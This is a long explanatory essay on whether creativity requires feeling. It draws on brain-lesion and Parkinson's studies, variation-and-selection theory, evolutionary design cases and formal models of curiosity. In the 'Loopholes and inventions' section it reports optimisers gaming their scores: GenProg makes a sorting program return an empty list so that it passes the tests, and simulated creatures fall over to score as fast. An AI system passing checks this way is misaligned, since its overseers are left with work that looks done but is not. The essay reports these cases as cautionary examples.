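These patients had the relevant feeling, but it no longer guided their behaviour. The failure was much closer to a loss of functional desire than of felt desire. If E.V.R.'s indecision had a similar cause, his case suggests that good decisions need an up-to-date ranking of options that controls behaviour, but it doesn't show that the ranking has to be felt.

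Patients with this damage can also still devise ways of doing things. In *Altered communicative decisions following ventromedial prefrontal lesions*, eight of them had to communicate without words with a partner they believed was either an adult or a child. The same person played both roles without knowing which one they were playing. The patients were motivated to communicate and found effective ways to do so, but unlike healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, they did not adjust their messages to their partner's supposed age.

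Very few patients with frontal damage have taken creativity tests, and the results are mixed. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* describes a study by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues in which damage to the right medial prefrontal cortex was associated with profoundly impaired originality. This seems to favour the view that feeling matters, because the medial prefrontal cortex includes the ventromedial part. But patients with damage to certain areas on the left, including some that are important for language, were more original. The researchers suggested that these areas normally favour stereotyped responses, which compete with unusual ideas. *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease Onto a Common Brain Circuit* includes a similar contrast, with lower scores after damage to the side of the frontal lobe and higher scores after damage to its tip.

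Results from frontotemporal dementia, which gradually damages the frontal lobes, are also puzzling. A conference abstract in *2nd Brazilian Symposium on Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* (2009) describes a comparison of 17 patients with 17 matched controls, which researchers made partly because others had reported patients who developed artistic talent. *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* cites this study as evidence that frontal damage lowers creativity. But the disease affects planning and attention as well as emotion, so we can't tell from a low score which loss was responsible.

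### Parkinson's disease and the urge to create

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical important to motivation and reward. Patients can take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which imitate it. Some patients begin to make art after starting treatment. Salvi, Leiker and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Dopaminergic Replacement Therapy on Creative Thinking and Insight Problem-Solving*, describe a man who wrote his first poems within a month of starting treatment, although his grandfather had written poetry and he was related to a well-known Irish poet.

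These cases let researchers observe what happens when the treatment changes. Lhommée, Batir and colleagues (2014), in *Dopamine and the Biology of Creativity*, studied 76 consecutive patients who had deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to control the symptoms. Before the operation, 11 of the patients had recently taken up creative work or greatly increased it. They painted, sculpted, wrote poems or, in one case, wrote a history book. They often worked late into the night, and some gave up meals or family obligations to continue. The researchers compared them with 22 patients who had shown little or no such change.

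The operation improved movement enough for doctors to reduce the drugs by about 69 per cent on average. In the creative group, the typical daily dose of agonists fell from 400 to 120 levodopa-equivalent milligrams. A year later, only 1 of the 11 patients was still creative to a clinically significant degree. Their median apathy score had doubled from 5 to 10 out of 42. But their score on tests of frontal lobe function had hardly changed, although they got worse at producing words on demand. Across all 33 patients, larger cuts in agonists went with larger falls in creative activity, with a correlation of 0.47.

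This is the strongest clinical evidence that drive matters to creative work. The patients kept most of their measured abilities but lost interest in using them. All of them had surgery, and nobody assigned them at random to keep or lose their drugs, so this wasn't strictly an experiment. A more serious limitation is that creativity was measured by rating how far patients had departed from their usual habits. The rating didn't capture whether their work was original, so someone who stayed up every night painting nearly identical pictures would have scored highly.

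Salvi and colleagues tested the quality of people's thinking instead. They gave 13 patients creativity tests twice, once on their usual drugs and once after a night without them. The patients listed uses for objects and took tests of convergent thinking, in which each problem has one right answer. In one type of problem, they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "sweet" for "tooth", "potato" and "heart". The drugs made no significant difference to any score. While taking them, the patients were less flexible than healthy people and solved fewer problems through sudden insight.

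With only 13 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and one night without drugs is a much smaller change than a year on a reduced dose. It still gives some support to the suspicion that the drugs increase artistic activity without improving ideas. Salvi and colleagues blame an "art bias", the habit of calling people creative because they make art. The patients seemed to share this bias, since those who had spent more years on a creative hobby considered themselves more creative, but their record of creative achievement did not predict how creative they thought they were.

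Colautti and colleagues combined ten studies, each of 10 to 36 patients taking dopamine drugs. On average, the patients did about as well as healthy people in tests of divergent thinking. The healthy group scored 0.095 of a standard deviation higher, with a margin of error from 0.31 in their favour to 0.12 in the patients' favour. Results varied so much between studies that a new one might plausibly find a large difference in either direction.

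Dopamine could still affect ideas despite this average, because the disease reduces dopamine and the drugs replace some of it, so harm from one and help from the other could cancel out. One of the ten studies avoided this problem by testing newly diagnosed patients before treatment and again after 12 weeks of it. Their fluency and flexibility improved, but their originality didn't improve significantly. Heldmann and colleagues compared patients with each other in *Creative thinking and cognitive estimation in Parkinson's disease* and found almost the reverse pattern, with those on higher doses giving more original answers. Across the studies that reported doses, the link between dose and performance was weak and just short of statistical significance.

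Even if better studies found that the drugs improve ideas, that wouldn't mean feeling had improved them, because dopamine has several effects. It influences pleasure and motivation, but researchers also think it weakens latent inhibition, the brain's way of keeping irrelevant things out of awareness. A patient might make more remote associations because the brain filters out less, and the euphoria might be a separate effect of the same drug.

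### From helping to being necessary

In the experiments on mood, people in neutral moods produced only slightly fewer or less original ideas than cheerful people, so even humans don't need a good mood to have ideas. But the participants in neutral moods may still have been mildly interested in the task or keen to do well, and none of the experiments removed such feelings. The Parkinson's patients who grew more apathetic as they gave up their art make it plausible that people need some kind of drive to sustain creative work, whether or not they must feel it.

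Even if all humans needed feeling to be inventive, that might be a fact about human brains rather than about invention in general, and some proposed explanations of how feeling helps suggest this. If a happy mood makes people more flexible, that is useful because people tend to get stuck in one line of thought. If dopamine brings in remote associations by weakening a filter, it helps only a mind that has such a filter and applies it too strictly. Even for humans a weaker filter isn't always better, since in Salvi and colleagues' study the patients with poorer inhibition did worse at problems with one right answer. A procedure that generates candidates in some other way may have no such habits or filter to overcome, and we can't learn from experiments on people whether it would need a mood.

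## How can variation and selection produce a new design?

Natural selection has no desires or values, but it has produced new designs for billions of years because some variants leave more descendants than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) lists some of the results. Bombardier beetles repel predators with explosive chemical reactions, and some microbes thrive in extreme radiation because they can repair their DNA.

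Selection isn't guided by future usefulness either. According to a leading theory, feathers first evolved in dinosaurs because they helped regulate temperature, and only later became useful for flight.

What animals want sometimes affects selection. For example, some flowers attract bats by reflecting the bats' calls, and presumably spread because hungry bats found them. But no animal's wants helped produce the microbes' repair system. Radiation killed the microbes that repaired themselves badly, and the others reproduced.

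Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". He means that something can do a job well even if neither it nor the process that made it understands what the job is or why the method works. He treats understanding as a late product of many simpler abilities that involve no understanding, which reverses our usual assumption that a clever design needs a cleverer designer. Someone who doubts his account of human understanding can still accept that the microbes are good at a kind of chemistry that nothing in their history understood.

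The first wing was new, it worked, and it was not copied from anything, so it could be called a new idea. If an idea has to be in somebody's mind, then natural selection has produced new designs but no new ideas. Even under that definition, the wing was both new and useful without anyone having wished for it.

### Campbell's theory of thought

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that human thought also depends on variation and selection. A thinker produces trial ideas without knowing which will succeed, tests them, and keeps the ones that work. Campbell called this "blind variation and selective retention". *Universal Selection Theory* quotes his claim that it is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method*, Karl Popper described the same mechanism as trial and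 error-elimination, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called it "generate and test".

The theory doesn't depend on an analogy with biology. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell's article didn't cite Darwin. Campbell drew instead on writers such as Poincaré and Alexander Bain. Poincaré's theory has the same two parts, with ideas combined unconsciously and then filtered for beauty. Bain published a similar account in 1855, before *On the Origin of Species* appeared.

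Trials can be blind without being random. Someone who tries ten keys in a lock from left to right is following a set order, but the trials are blind because the person doesn't know which key will fit. Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has done most to develop the theory, admits that he once confused blindness with randomness.

He now defines the terms with three numbers between 0 and 1, all from the point of view of the person who has the idea. The first, *p*, is how likely the idea was to come to mind at the start. The second, *u*, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, *v*, is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. The idea's creativity is then

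*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes creativity as inversely related to "sightedness", the opposite of blindness. He defines sightedness as *p* × *u* × *v*, where *p* is how likely the idea was to come to mind, *u* is how useful it is, and *v* is how far the person already knew it would be useful. Creativity is (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*). In his example, an unlikely idea (*p* = 0.1) turns out to be very useful (*u* = 0.9), and the person had an informed hunch that it would be (*v* = 0.5). Its sightedness is only 0.045, and its creativity is about 0.41. If an idea comes to mind at once, works perfectly, and was certain to work as far as the person knew, its sightedness is 1 and its creativity is 0.

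This conclusion is nearly true by definition. If we call an idea creative only when its usefulness was in some doubt, then no creative idea was certain to succeed. *Universal Selection Theory* acknowledges a similar worry about Campbell's claim, but replies that the claim can also be put in a form that evidence could refute. Simonton tried to do this by predicting that prolific creators have more successes only because they make more attempts, and that their success rate is the same as anyone else's. Several studies challenged this prediction, and he now thinks it was misleading to apply a theory about trial thoughts to finished works.

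Campbell's theory therefore explains little about how people come up with particular ideas. But it does show that when nobody knows the answer, any inventor can make progress only by trying things that might fail.

### A worked example

An evolutionary algorithm does this trying mechanically. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kilograms and has given each of six items a score for usefulness:

- tent: 4 kg, 9 points
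- stove: 3 kg, 5 points
- rope: 3 kg, 4 points
- blanket: 2 kg, 4 points
- lamp: 1 kg, 3 points
- water filter: 2 kg, 6 points

A program can represent any selection of items as six digits, in the order of the list, with 1 for each item the hiker takes and 0 for each item left behind. The selection's score is the total of its points, or zero if it weighs more than 10 kilograms. The program begins with four random selections, A to D.

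| Candidate | Origin | Digits | Contents | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 110000 | Tent, stove | 7 kg | 14 |
| B | Random | 001110 | Rope, blanket, lamp | 6 kg | 11 |
| C | Random | 100110 | Tent, blanket, lamp | 7 kg | 16 |
| D | Random | 111010 | Tent, stove, rope, lamp | 11 kg | 0 |
| E | Start of A, end of C | 110010 | Tent, stove, lamp | 8 kg | 17 |
| F | Start of C, end of A | 100100 | Tent, blanket | 6 kg | 13 |
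| G | E with its last digit changed | 110011 | Tent, stove, lamp, filter | 10 kg | 23 |
| H | F with its first digit changed | 000100 | Blanket | 2 kg | 4 |

Selection keeps A and C, which have the highest scores. Crossover then cuts both after the fourth digit and swaps their endings, which gives E and F. E scores higher than both of its parents. Mutation then changes one random digit in each new candidate. In F it removes the tent, which leaves the hiker with only a blanket. In E it adds the water filter, and the result, G, is the best of the 64 possible combinations of items.

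None of the four starting candidates contained a filter, so copying and crossover alone could not have produced G. The mutation that added the filter was made without any information about whether it would help, as was the one that removed the tent. A person would probably have chosen the filter early, since nothing on the list offers more points per kilogram. The program identified the filter as useful only by adding one and calculating the new score.

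A program could check every selection from so few items, but 60 items would give more than a billion billion selections, so a method that builds on partial successes becomes much more attractive. Finding G is still exploration in Boden's terms, because the hiker's list allowed it from the start.

### NASA's antenna

The same kind of procedure produced the antenna that NASA launched in 2006 for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites that measured the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetosphere. The original specification required the antenna to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. It also had to provide a minimum signal strength over a broad range of angles and reflect little power back at the frequencies used for sending and receiving.

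Linden and colleagues restricted the search to wire antennas with four identical arms. Each candidate was a set of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". The program followed the instructions to build one arm, made three copies of it, and simulated the complete antenna. It then calculated a score, where lower was better, by multiplying penalties for reflected power, weak signals, and the number of directions in which the signal fell below the minimum. Reducing reflected power stopped improving the score once an antenna did comfortably better than required.

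The program started from random designs and finished the initial design in about 10 hours, according to SpaceNews. After the change of orbit, a four-armed antenna was no longer suitable, because its symmetry left a dead spot directly overhead. The engineers switched to a single arm, ruled out branches, which had been difficult to build accurately, and had a new antenna within a month.

NASA had also hired a contractor to design an antenna by conventional methods. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the engineers tested pairs on a model of the spacecraft. A pair of conventional antennas was 38 per cent efficient, a mixed pair was 80 per cent efficient, and a pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one.

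These figures come from the team that evolved the antenna. They compare it with only one contractor's design, so another engineer might have done better. But the team thought that expert designers would probably not have produced a similar shape. The engineers had specified the type of antenna, the permitted building steps and the required performance, but had not foreseen the crooked wire that met those requirements.

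### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, placed fewer constraints on the procedure in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a chip that software can rewire, and let the program configure 100 cells in one corner. A string of 1,800 binary digits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

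This would have been easy with a clock to time the signal, but the circuit had none. Its cells responded in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The program loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best of the first 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it appeared to work, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

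Thompson specified what the output should do, but not how the circuit should produce it. Engineers normally use the cells of such a chip as on-off switches, but during the run the circuits produced intermediate voltages that would have looked absurd to a digital designer. Only 32 cells affected the final circuit's performance, and some of those had no wired connection through which they could affect the output. When Thompson held one of these unconnected cells at a constant value, the circuit worked much worse. He suspected that the cells influenced each other through the power supply or electromagnetic effects but did not establish which, so the circuit worked before anyone, including him, fully understood how.

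The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, but not when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. An ordinary designer would have tried to avoid these weaknesses, but the evolving circuits had been scored in only one part of the chip and at roughly one temperature, so selection had not favoured those that would work in other conditions.

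### Loopholes and inventions

An evolved design can score well and still be useless. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories about surprising results and published 32 of the 90 they received. They picked the most striking stories, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such surprises occur, but it does show several ways they happen.

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground. He scored them by their average speed over ten seconds, and hoped for useful limbs or snake-like movement. The program instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, sometimes with a somersault that carried them further. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

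Another program, GenProg, repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the sorting program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In a lens design problem, an evolved solution was twice as good as two kinds of design that earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal. But nobody had thought to limit lens thickness, and one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

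In other cases the researchers were pleased with the results. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, so that it could cope with a broken leg. Their program grouped walks by how often each foot touched the ground and looked for the fastest walk in each group. One group required that no foot ever touch the ground, which the team assumed was impossible, but the program found a walk in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and moved on its elbows.

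Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense food beneath them and which way to turn, but not the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many and lose a few points. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps. This was a legitimate solution, although it would presumably fail on a trail of a different length.

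Peter Bentley set out to evolve furniture in the 1990s, after professional designers told him that computers could not invent even a table. His program rewarded a flat top, low weight and the ability to stay upright under a load. It started from random shapes and produced a four-legged table, one with a small, heavy base, and one with a flat base and a weight inside. Somebody built one of these tables, and people used it for nearly two decades. People had long made four-legged tables, but the program had no tables to copy, much as Boden's girl had never read *Macbeth*.

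### Creative surprise

The elbow-walking robot and the empty list both surprised the researchers, and both did well on the score the researchers had written. A definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, helps to explain how they differ. He describes a creative surprise as an idea that is high in someone's preference ordering but low in their search ordering. The preference ordering ranks options by how good they are, and the search ordering is the order in which the person would consider them.

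His main example is the car. To an engineer who knew only horse-drawn vehicles, lighting a fire inside one would have seemed very likely to destroy it, so the engineer would have considered vehicles with fires in them very late in the search. The internal combustion engine was a creative surprise because it involved a fire and worked very well. Setting fire to a buggy would not have been creative if the buggy had simply burned. A one-in-a-million physical event is also not creative just because nobody expected it.

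On this account, the robot's walk was creative because the researchers wanted a fast walk that didn't use the feet and had not thought one existed. The empty list was just as unexpected, but it ranked low in the programmers' preference ordering because they wanted a program that sorted numbers. It scored well only because the tests failed to capture what the programmers wanted.

Simonton's formula has a similar structure. An idea with a low initial probability comes late in the search, but if it is useful, it ranks highly once found. Neither account requires the searcher to feel anything, because a formula can supply the preference ordering and a rule for producing the next candidate can supply the search ordering. Yudkowsky does write about a pleasant shock, but the observer feels it.

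This makes creativity relative to a particular search. If Cully's team had started by considering upside-down robots, the elbow walk would not have surprised them. A searcher that always considered the best option first would never produce anything creative by its own standards, however good its designs were. Similarly, we don't usually call people creative for looking up the right answer, even if it impresses someone who didn't know it.

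The account also requires a standard for judging options. Yudkowsky regards this as the one rule creativity can't break, because without a standard there would be no reason to choose one option over another. In the engineering cases, people supplied the standard, and the search didn't need to care about it. That people supplied it is a reason to ask where standards come from.

### When good designs are rare

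A search can fail even with an excellent standard for judging candidates. Ventura and Brown argue in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs* that plain search is hopeless in all but simple domains because valuable things are too rare. They measure this rarity by density, the number of good candidates divided by the number of possible ones.

Of the 17,576 possible strings of three letters, 1,340 (about 7.6 per cent) are valid English words according to a Scrabble dictionary, so 50 random attempts would find at least one word about 98 per cent of the time. Ventura and Brown then consider the library in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. They roughly estimate that 1 in 10^655,980 of these books contains only English words. Most of those would still be gibberish, because the words could be in any order.

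This is a good argument against generating complete books at random, but it is much weaker against a search that can build on partial successes. There are about 10 to the power of 541 ways to fill Thompson's string of 1,800 digits. His program tested only about 250,000 candidates, and none of the first 50 could do the task at all. It succeeded because a circuit that was slightly better at separating the tones got a slightly higher score, and so was more likely to have descendants.

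Thompson's earlier experiments, which gave no such partial credit, failed. They checked only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. So the density argument identifies a real condition for success. A program needs either a domain in which good designs are common or a score that gives credit to designs on the way to being good. Signal strength is a natural score of this kind for an antenna, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a great novel.

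Ventura and Brown suggest searching for programs that produce valuable objects, instead of searching for the objects themselves. They think the most interesting objects are those that a short program can produce, but only by running for a long time. A page of identical letters is trivial because a short program can produce it quickly. A page of random letters has no short program, because the program would more or less have to contain the whole page. Searching only short programs leaves far fewer candidates, though someone still has to find a way to recognise the good ones. The antenna team did something a little similar when they evolved building instructions instead of finished shapes.

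Even a score that gives partial credit doesn't guarantee success. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation. They showed that all search methods that never retry a candidate perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

For example, suppose there are three candidates and each scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible ways to assign the scores. If the first candidate scores 1, four of these remain. The second candidate scores 1 in two of those four, and so does the third. We therefore have no reason to try one before the other. The same is true if the first candidate scores 0. With more candidates, we still can't use the scores we've seen to predict the others.

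Real problems generally aren't like a random choice among all these assignments. If they were, the theorem would be a decisive objection. Bending an antenna's wire very slightly usually leaves it working about as well as before, so a good antenna is a sensible place to look for a better one. Evolutionary algorithms rely on such regularities. The theorem does rule out a method that works well on every problem without any assumptions. But the useful assumptions may come from an engineer who chose the right building steps, or from the way wires behave, and neither requires the program to have a desire.

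### Guided guesses

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, whom Simonton lists among the opponents of Campbell's theory, doubts that human thought varies blindly as organisms do. She agrees that blind variation need not be random. In biology, mutations are undirected, meaning that an organism's needs don't make helpful ones more likely. A drought doesn't cause plants to produce more mutations for surviving it. But in a 2010 paper she argued that people's hypotheses are guided, because the problem they are working on affects which ideas occur to them.

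Art Fry's bookmark seems to support her, because his problem reminded him of one particular glue, so he didn't have to run through 3M's products at random. Spencer Silver's discovery of that glue fits Campbell's theory better.

*The Principle of Blind Variation* replies that the knowledge that guides us came from earlier trial and error. Fry knew about the glue because Silver had found it by accident, and Silver's skill as a chemist rested on many earlier experiments, some of which must have failed. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) similarly argue that variation and selection is usually the best explanation of how a system comes to meet some criterion.

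This reply may be right about where knowledge comes from, but it doesn't answer Kronfeldner's objection. Even if all of Fry's knowledge came from trial and error, he was no longer guessing blindly once he had it. To explain why he thought of that glue then, we need to know how the problem and his memory brought it to mind, and a history of earlier trials doesn't show that.

Her objection doesn't apply to the engineering cases, since Thompson's program produced a working circuit from undirected mutations. But it does make it risky to infer that human inventors work blindly just because a blind process can invent something. Guidance can also greatly reduce the number of designs a search has to try. Linden and colleagues describe their method as replacing an engineer's intelligent search through a small number of designs with an automated search through millions. The engineer needs fewer because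 she knows a lot about antennas, and such knowledge can guide a search whether or not anyone feels anything about the result. Some recent programs use a language model to propose the candidates, so automated variation no longer has to be blind.

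## Can a calculation do the work of curiosity and boredom?

Curiosity leads people to investigate things before they know whether the results will be useful, and boredom keeps them from doing the same thing for ever. Inventors seem to need both. Spencer Silver had no use for a weak glue when he discovered one, and a chemist who cared only about strong glues might have thrown it away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a mind could manage without feeling curiosity or boredom. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a warning against building AI that far surpasses people. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the book's online supplement, they answer readers who hope that such an AI would develop human feelings because they are useful. They agree that any effective mind has to investigate what it doesn't understand. People also enjoy investigating and value knowledge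 for its own sake, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind could do without these parts of curiosity. They call it a false dilemma to suppose that a mind must either delight in discovery or never investigate anything.

### Paying for an answer

A mind without curiosity could instead estimate how much better its decisions would be if it knew more. Decision theorists call this the value of information. For a test with several possible results, the formula is

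VOI = Σₛ P(*s*) × maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *s*] − maxₐ E[U(*a*)]

*s* is a result of the test, P(*s*) is its probability, *a* is an option, and U(*a*) is how good the outcome of that option would be. E is an average weighted by probability, and "max" picks the best option. The formula subtracts how well we expect to do if we choose now from how well we expect to do if we choose after seeing the result.

Suppose a company has to choose between two glues. The old one will certainly earn £50,000. The new one has a 40 per cent chance of earning £100,000 and will otherwise earn nothing, so it would earn £40,000 on average. Without more information, the company should sell the old glue.

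A perfect test would show whether the new glue was any good. Four times in ten, the company would sell the new glue and earn £100,000, and the rest of the time it would sell the old one and earn £50,000. That averages £70,000, so the test is worth up to £20,000.

Suppose the test gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, whether the glue is good or bad. In 100 such cases, the new glue would pass 44 times, and in 32 of those it would be good. The company would earn £100,000 in each of these 32 cases, nothing in the 12 where a bad glue passed, and £50,000 from the old glue in each of the other 56. The average is £60,000, so this test is worth £10,000.

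A test that was right 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because even a pass would raise the new glue's chances only to 50 per cent, no better than the old glue's. A curious chemist might want to run it anyway, but the company has no reason to pay for a result that can't improve its choice.

It is harder to see how a calculation could replace curiosity when nobody can list the possible benefits of investigating. Someone might dig up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have instincts about what is worth investigating because those instincts were useful during human evolution. A mind without them could learn from past cases that some kinds of information prove useful for unforeseen reasons, and adopt a policy for when to investigate. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured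 soil only when digging took little effort. It could then revise the policy as results came in, much faster than evolution changes instincts.

This answer works well for surprises that resemble earlier ones, but less well for discoveries with no useful precedent, where human curiosity isn't very reliable either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long content to explain lightning by Thor's anger, and that the mathematics that actually explains it bores many students.

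A bigger weakness is that nobody has built the mind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Their example of a system that does well without feelings is Stockfish, a program that plays chess better than any human. It must choose which lines of play deserve more calculation, which is a small version of the same problem, but it never has to discover the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every AI would calculate the value of information, and they allow that some might acquire drives of their own. Their argument depends only on there being several ways to do what curiosity does.

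The calculation also needs a purpose, because information is valuable in this sense only if it helps to achieve something. The company in the example wanted to make money. The calculation could rank the pebbles on Polanyi's beach as low as a passionate scientist would, but only after someone had decided what the knowledge was for.

### Levers and cheesecake

Boredom has a counterpart in the trade-off between exploring (trying something unfamiliar) and exploiting (sticking with the best thing found so far). In the textbook example, a player faces a row of levers that give different rewards and does not have time to pull them all.

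We can work out the answer for two levers. One always pays 5 coins. The other is untested, with a 20 per cent chance that it pays 10 coins on every pull and an 80 per cent chance that it never pays anything. Suppose we have *n* pulls. If we stay with the familiar lever, we get 5*n* coins. If we try the untested lever first, and go back if it pays nothing, we can expect 0.2 × 10*n* + 0.8 × 5(*n* − 1) = 6*n* − 4 coins.

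Trying the new lever is therefore a mistake with three pulls left, makes no difference with four, and is worthwhile with five or more. A program that did this calculation would look adventurous with a hundred pulls left and set in its ways with two, but it wouldn't need to be bored with the first lever to try the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of a superintelligent AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further improvement was likely to be tiny, it would switch to the best recipe and eat that for the rest of time. It would know that a human would be bored, but would have no reason to care.

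The calculation does only part of what boredom does. It gives a reason to try something new as long as there may be something better to find. But a person who is sick of the best cheesecake will happily eat a slightly worse one for a change, and the calculation gives no reason to do that. This hardly matters in antenna design, where the aim is a better antenna. It matters more in the arts, where people want variety as well as quality.

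Yudkowsky and Soares's AI behaves like this because its preferences include no penalty for boredom, but a designer could add one. The criterion would then reward novelty directly, whether or not it helped with another goal.

### A reward for learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on a criterion of this kind since 1990. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a system with a model of what it has observed and a learning algorithm that improves the model. The system receives a curiosity reward each time the model gets better. A separate component selects the actions predicted to bring the most reward.

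One way to measure improvement is by compression, because anyone who has found a pattern in some data can describe the data more briefly. If L is the number of binary digits a model needs to describe everything the system has observed so far, the reward for a step of learning is

reward = L(old model) − L(new model)

Suppose the system has recorded a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Until it finds the pattern, it has to store all thousand. Afterwards it can store a short rule instead, which might take 50 digits, and it gets a reward of 950 for the digits saved. More digits of the same kind then earn almost no reward, because the system has nothing left to learn from them.

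It would be simpler to reward the system for surprise, meaning wrong predictions, but it would never stop making wrong predictions about a screen of random noise. Suppose a system visits three screens four times each and predicts whether each dot will be black or white. These made-up figures show how the two rewards would differ.

| Screen | Wrong predictions per 100, visit by visit | Total reward for surprise | Total reward for improvement |
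|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 200 | 0 |
| Hidden pattern | 50, 30, 10, 0 | 90 | 50 |

A system rewarded for surprise would keep watching the noise and never learn anything. A system rewarded for improvement would get no reward from the noise or the blank screen, so it would do best to study the pattern and then look for another. It would behave as if both total confusion and complete familiarity were boring.

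In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber relates this to beauty. Data seem more beautiful to an observer who can compress them further, but familiar beauty is boring, so how interesting data are depends on how fast their beauty is increasing. An unusually large jump counts as a discovery. Poincaré also thought that beauty guided mathematicians, but he treated it as something they feel, whereas Schmidhuber treats it as a quantity that a program can calculate.

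Schmidhuber calls the reward "fun", but he defines fun as the improvement of the model and doesn't require anyone to feel it. The word "surprise" is similarly ambiguous. Yannakakis and Liapis note in *Searching for Surprise* that the psychologist Paul Ekman counted surprise among six basic emotions, while several cognitive scientists treat it as a reaction to a mismatch between what we expected and what happened, which a program can detect. If a system reliably sought out whatever it could learn from, we could reasonably say that it had a functional desire to learn, but we still wouldn't know whether it felt that desire.

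A curiosity reward has an advantage over a value-of-information calculation because it needs no outside purpose. According to *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), it leads a system to explore even when other rewards are rare or absent. But what the system can learn may not be worth learning. If the pebbles on Polanyi's beach got steadily smaller towards the sea, a system could earn a good reward by working out the rate. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly complain that puzzle games easily distract human curiosity.

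A difficult pattern also looks like noise until the learner makes progress with it. A system that moved on whenever it stopped improving would abandon many problems that are hard at first, including most of those that take people years. Richard Drew might have earned little reward for long stretches of his work on masking tape. Schmidhuber's separate action-choosing component could in principle persist through such stretches, since it aims at future reward, but it would need some basis for expecting progress.

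### Goals that mislead

Some researchers think that a fixed goal hinders discovery. When Adrian Thompson scored his circuits, he gave credit for partial success. This works only if the steps towards a good design score better than the alternatives, but sometimes they score worse.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that holds a finger at each end and tightens when you try to pull them out. To escape, you first have to push your fingers further in. Scoring each attempt by how far apart the fingers were would therefore lead away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley call an objective like this deceptive.

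The problem probably gets worse as objectives become more ambitious. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that their scores then become a poorer guide to which direction to go in. It is easy to tell which of two antennas has the stronger signal, but nobody in 1800 could have scored inventions by how close they came to a computer, because the steps towards one, such as looms controlled by punched cards, didn't look like computers.

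Budd and Scarfe (2026) mention in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* that YouTube began as a video dating site. This is a good illustration, but it can't show how often a detour helps, because nobody collects the stories of dating sites that changed direction and failed. The memoirs of successful scientists have the same flaw as evidence.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to stop rewarding progress and reward difference instead. Their method, novelty search, is an evolutionary algorithm with a different score:

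1. A person decides how to describe what a candidate does, and how to measure the distance between two such descriptions.
2. The program tries out each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares this behaviour with those of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates, finds the *k* most similar ones, and averages their distances.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the candidate goes into the archive.
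5. The program breeds from the candidates with the highest averages and starts again.

The score for a candidate *x*, whose nearest neighbours are *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ, is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

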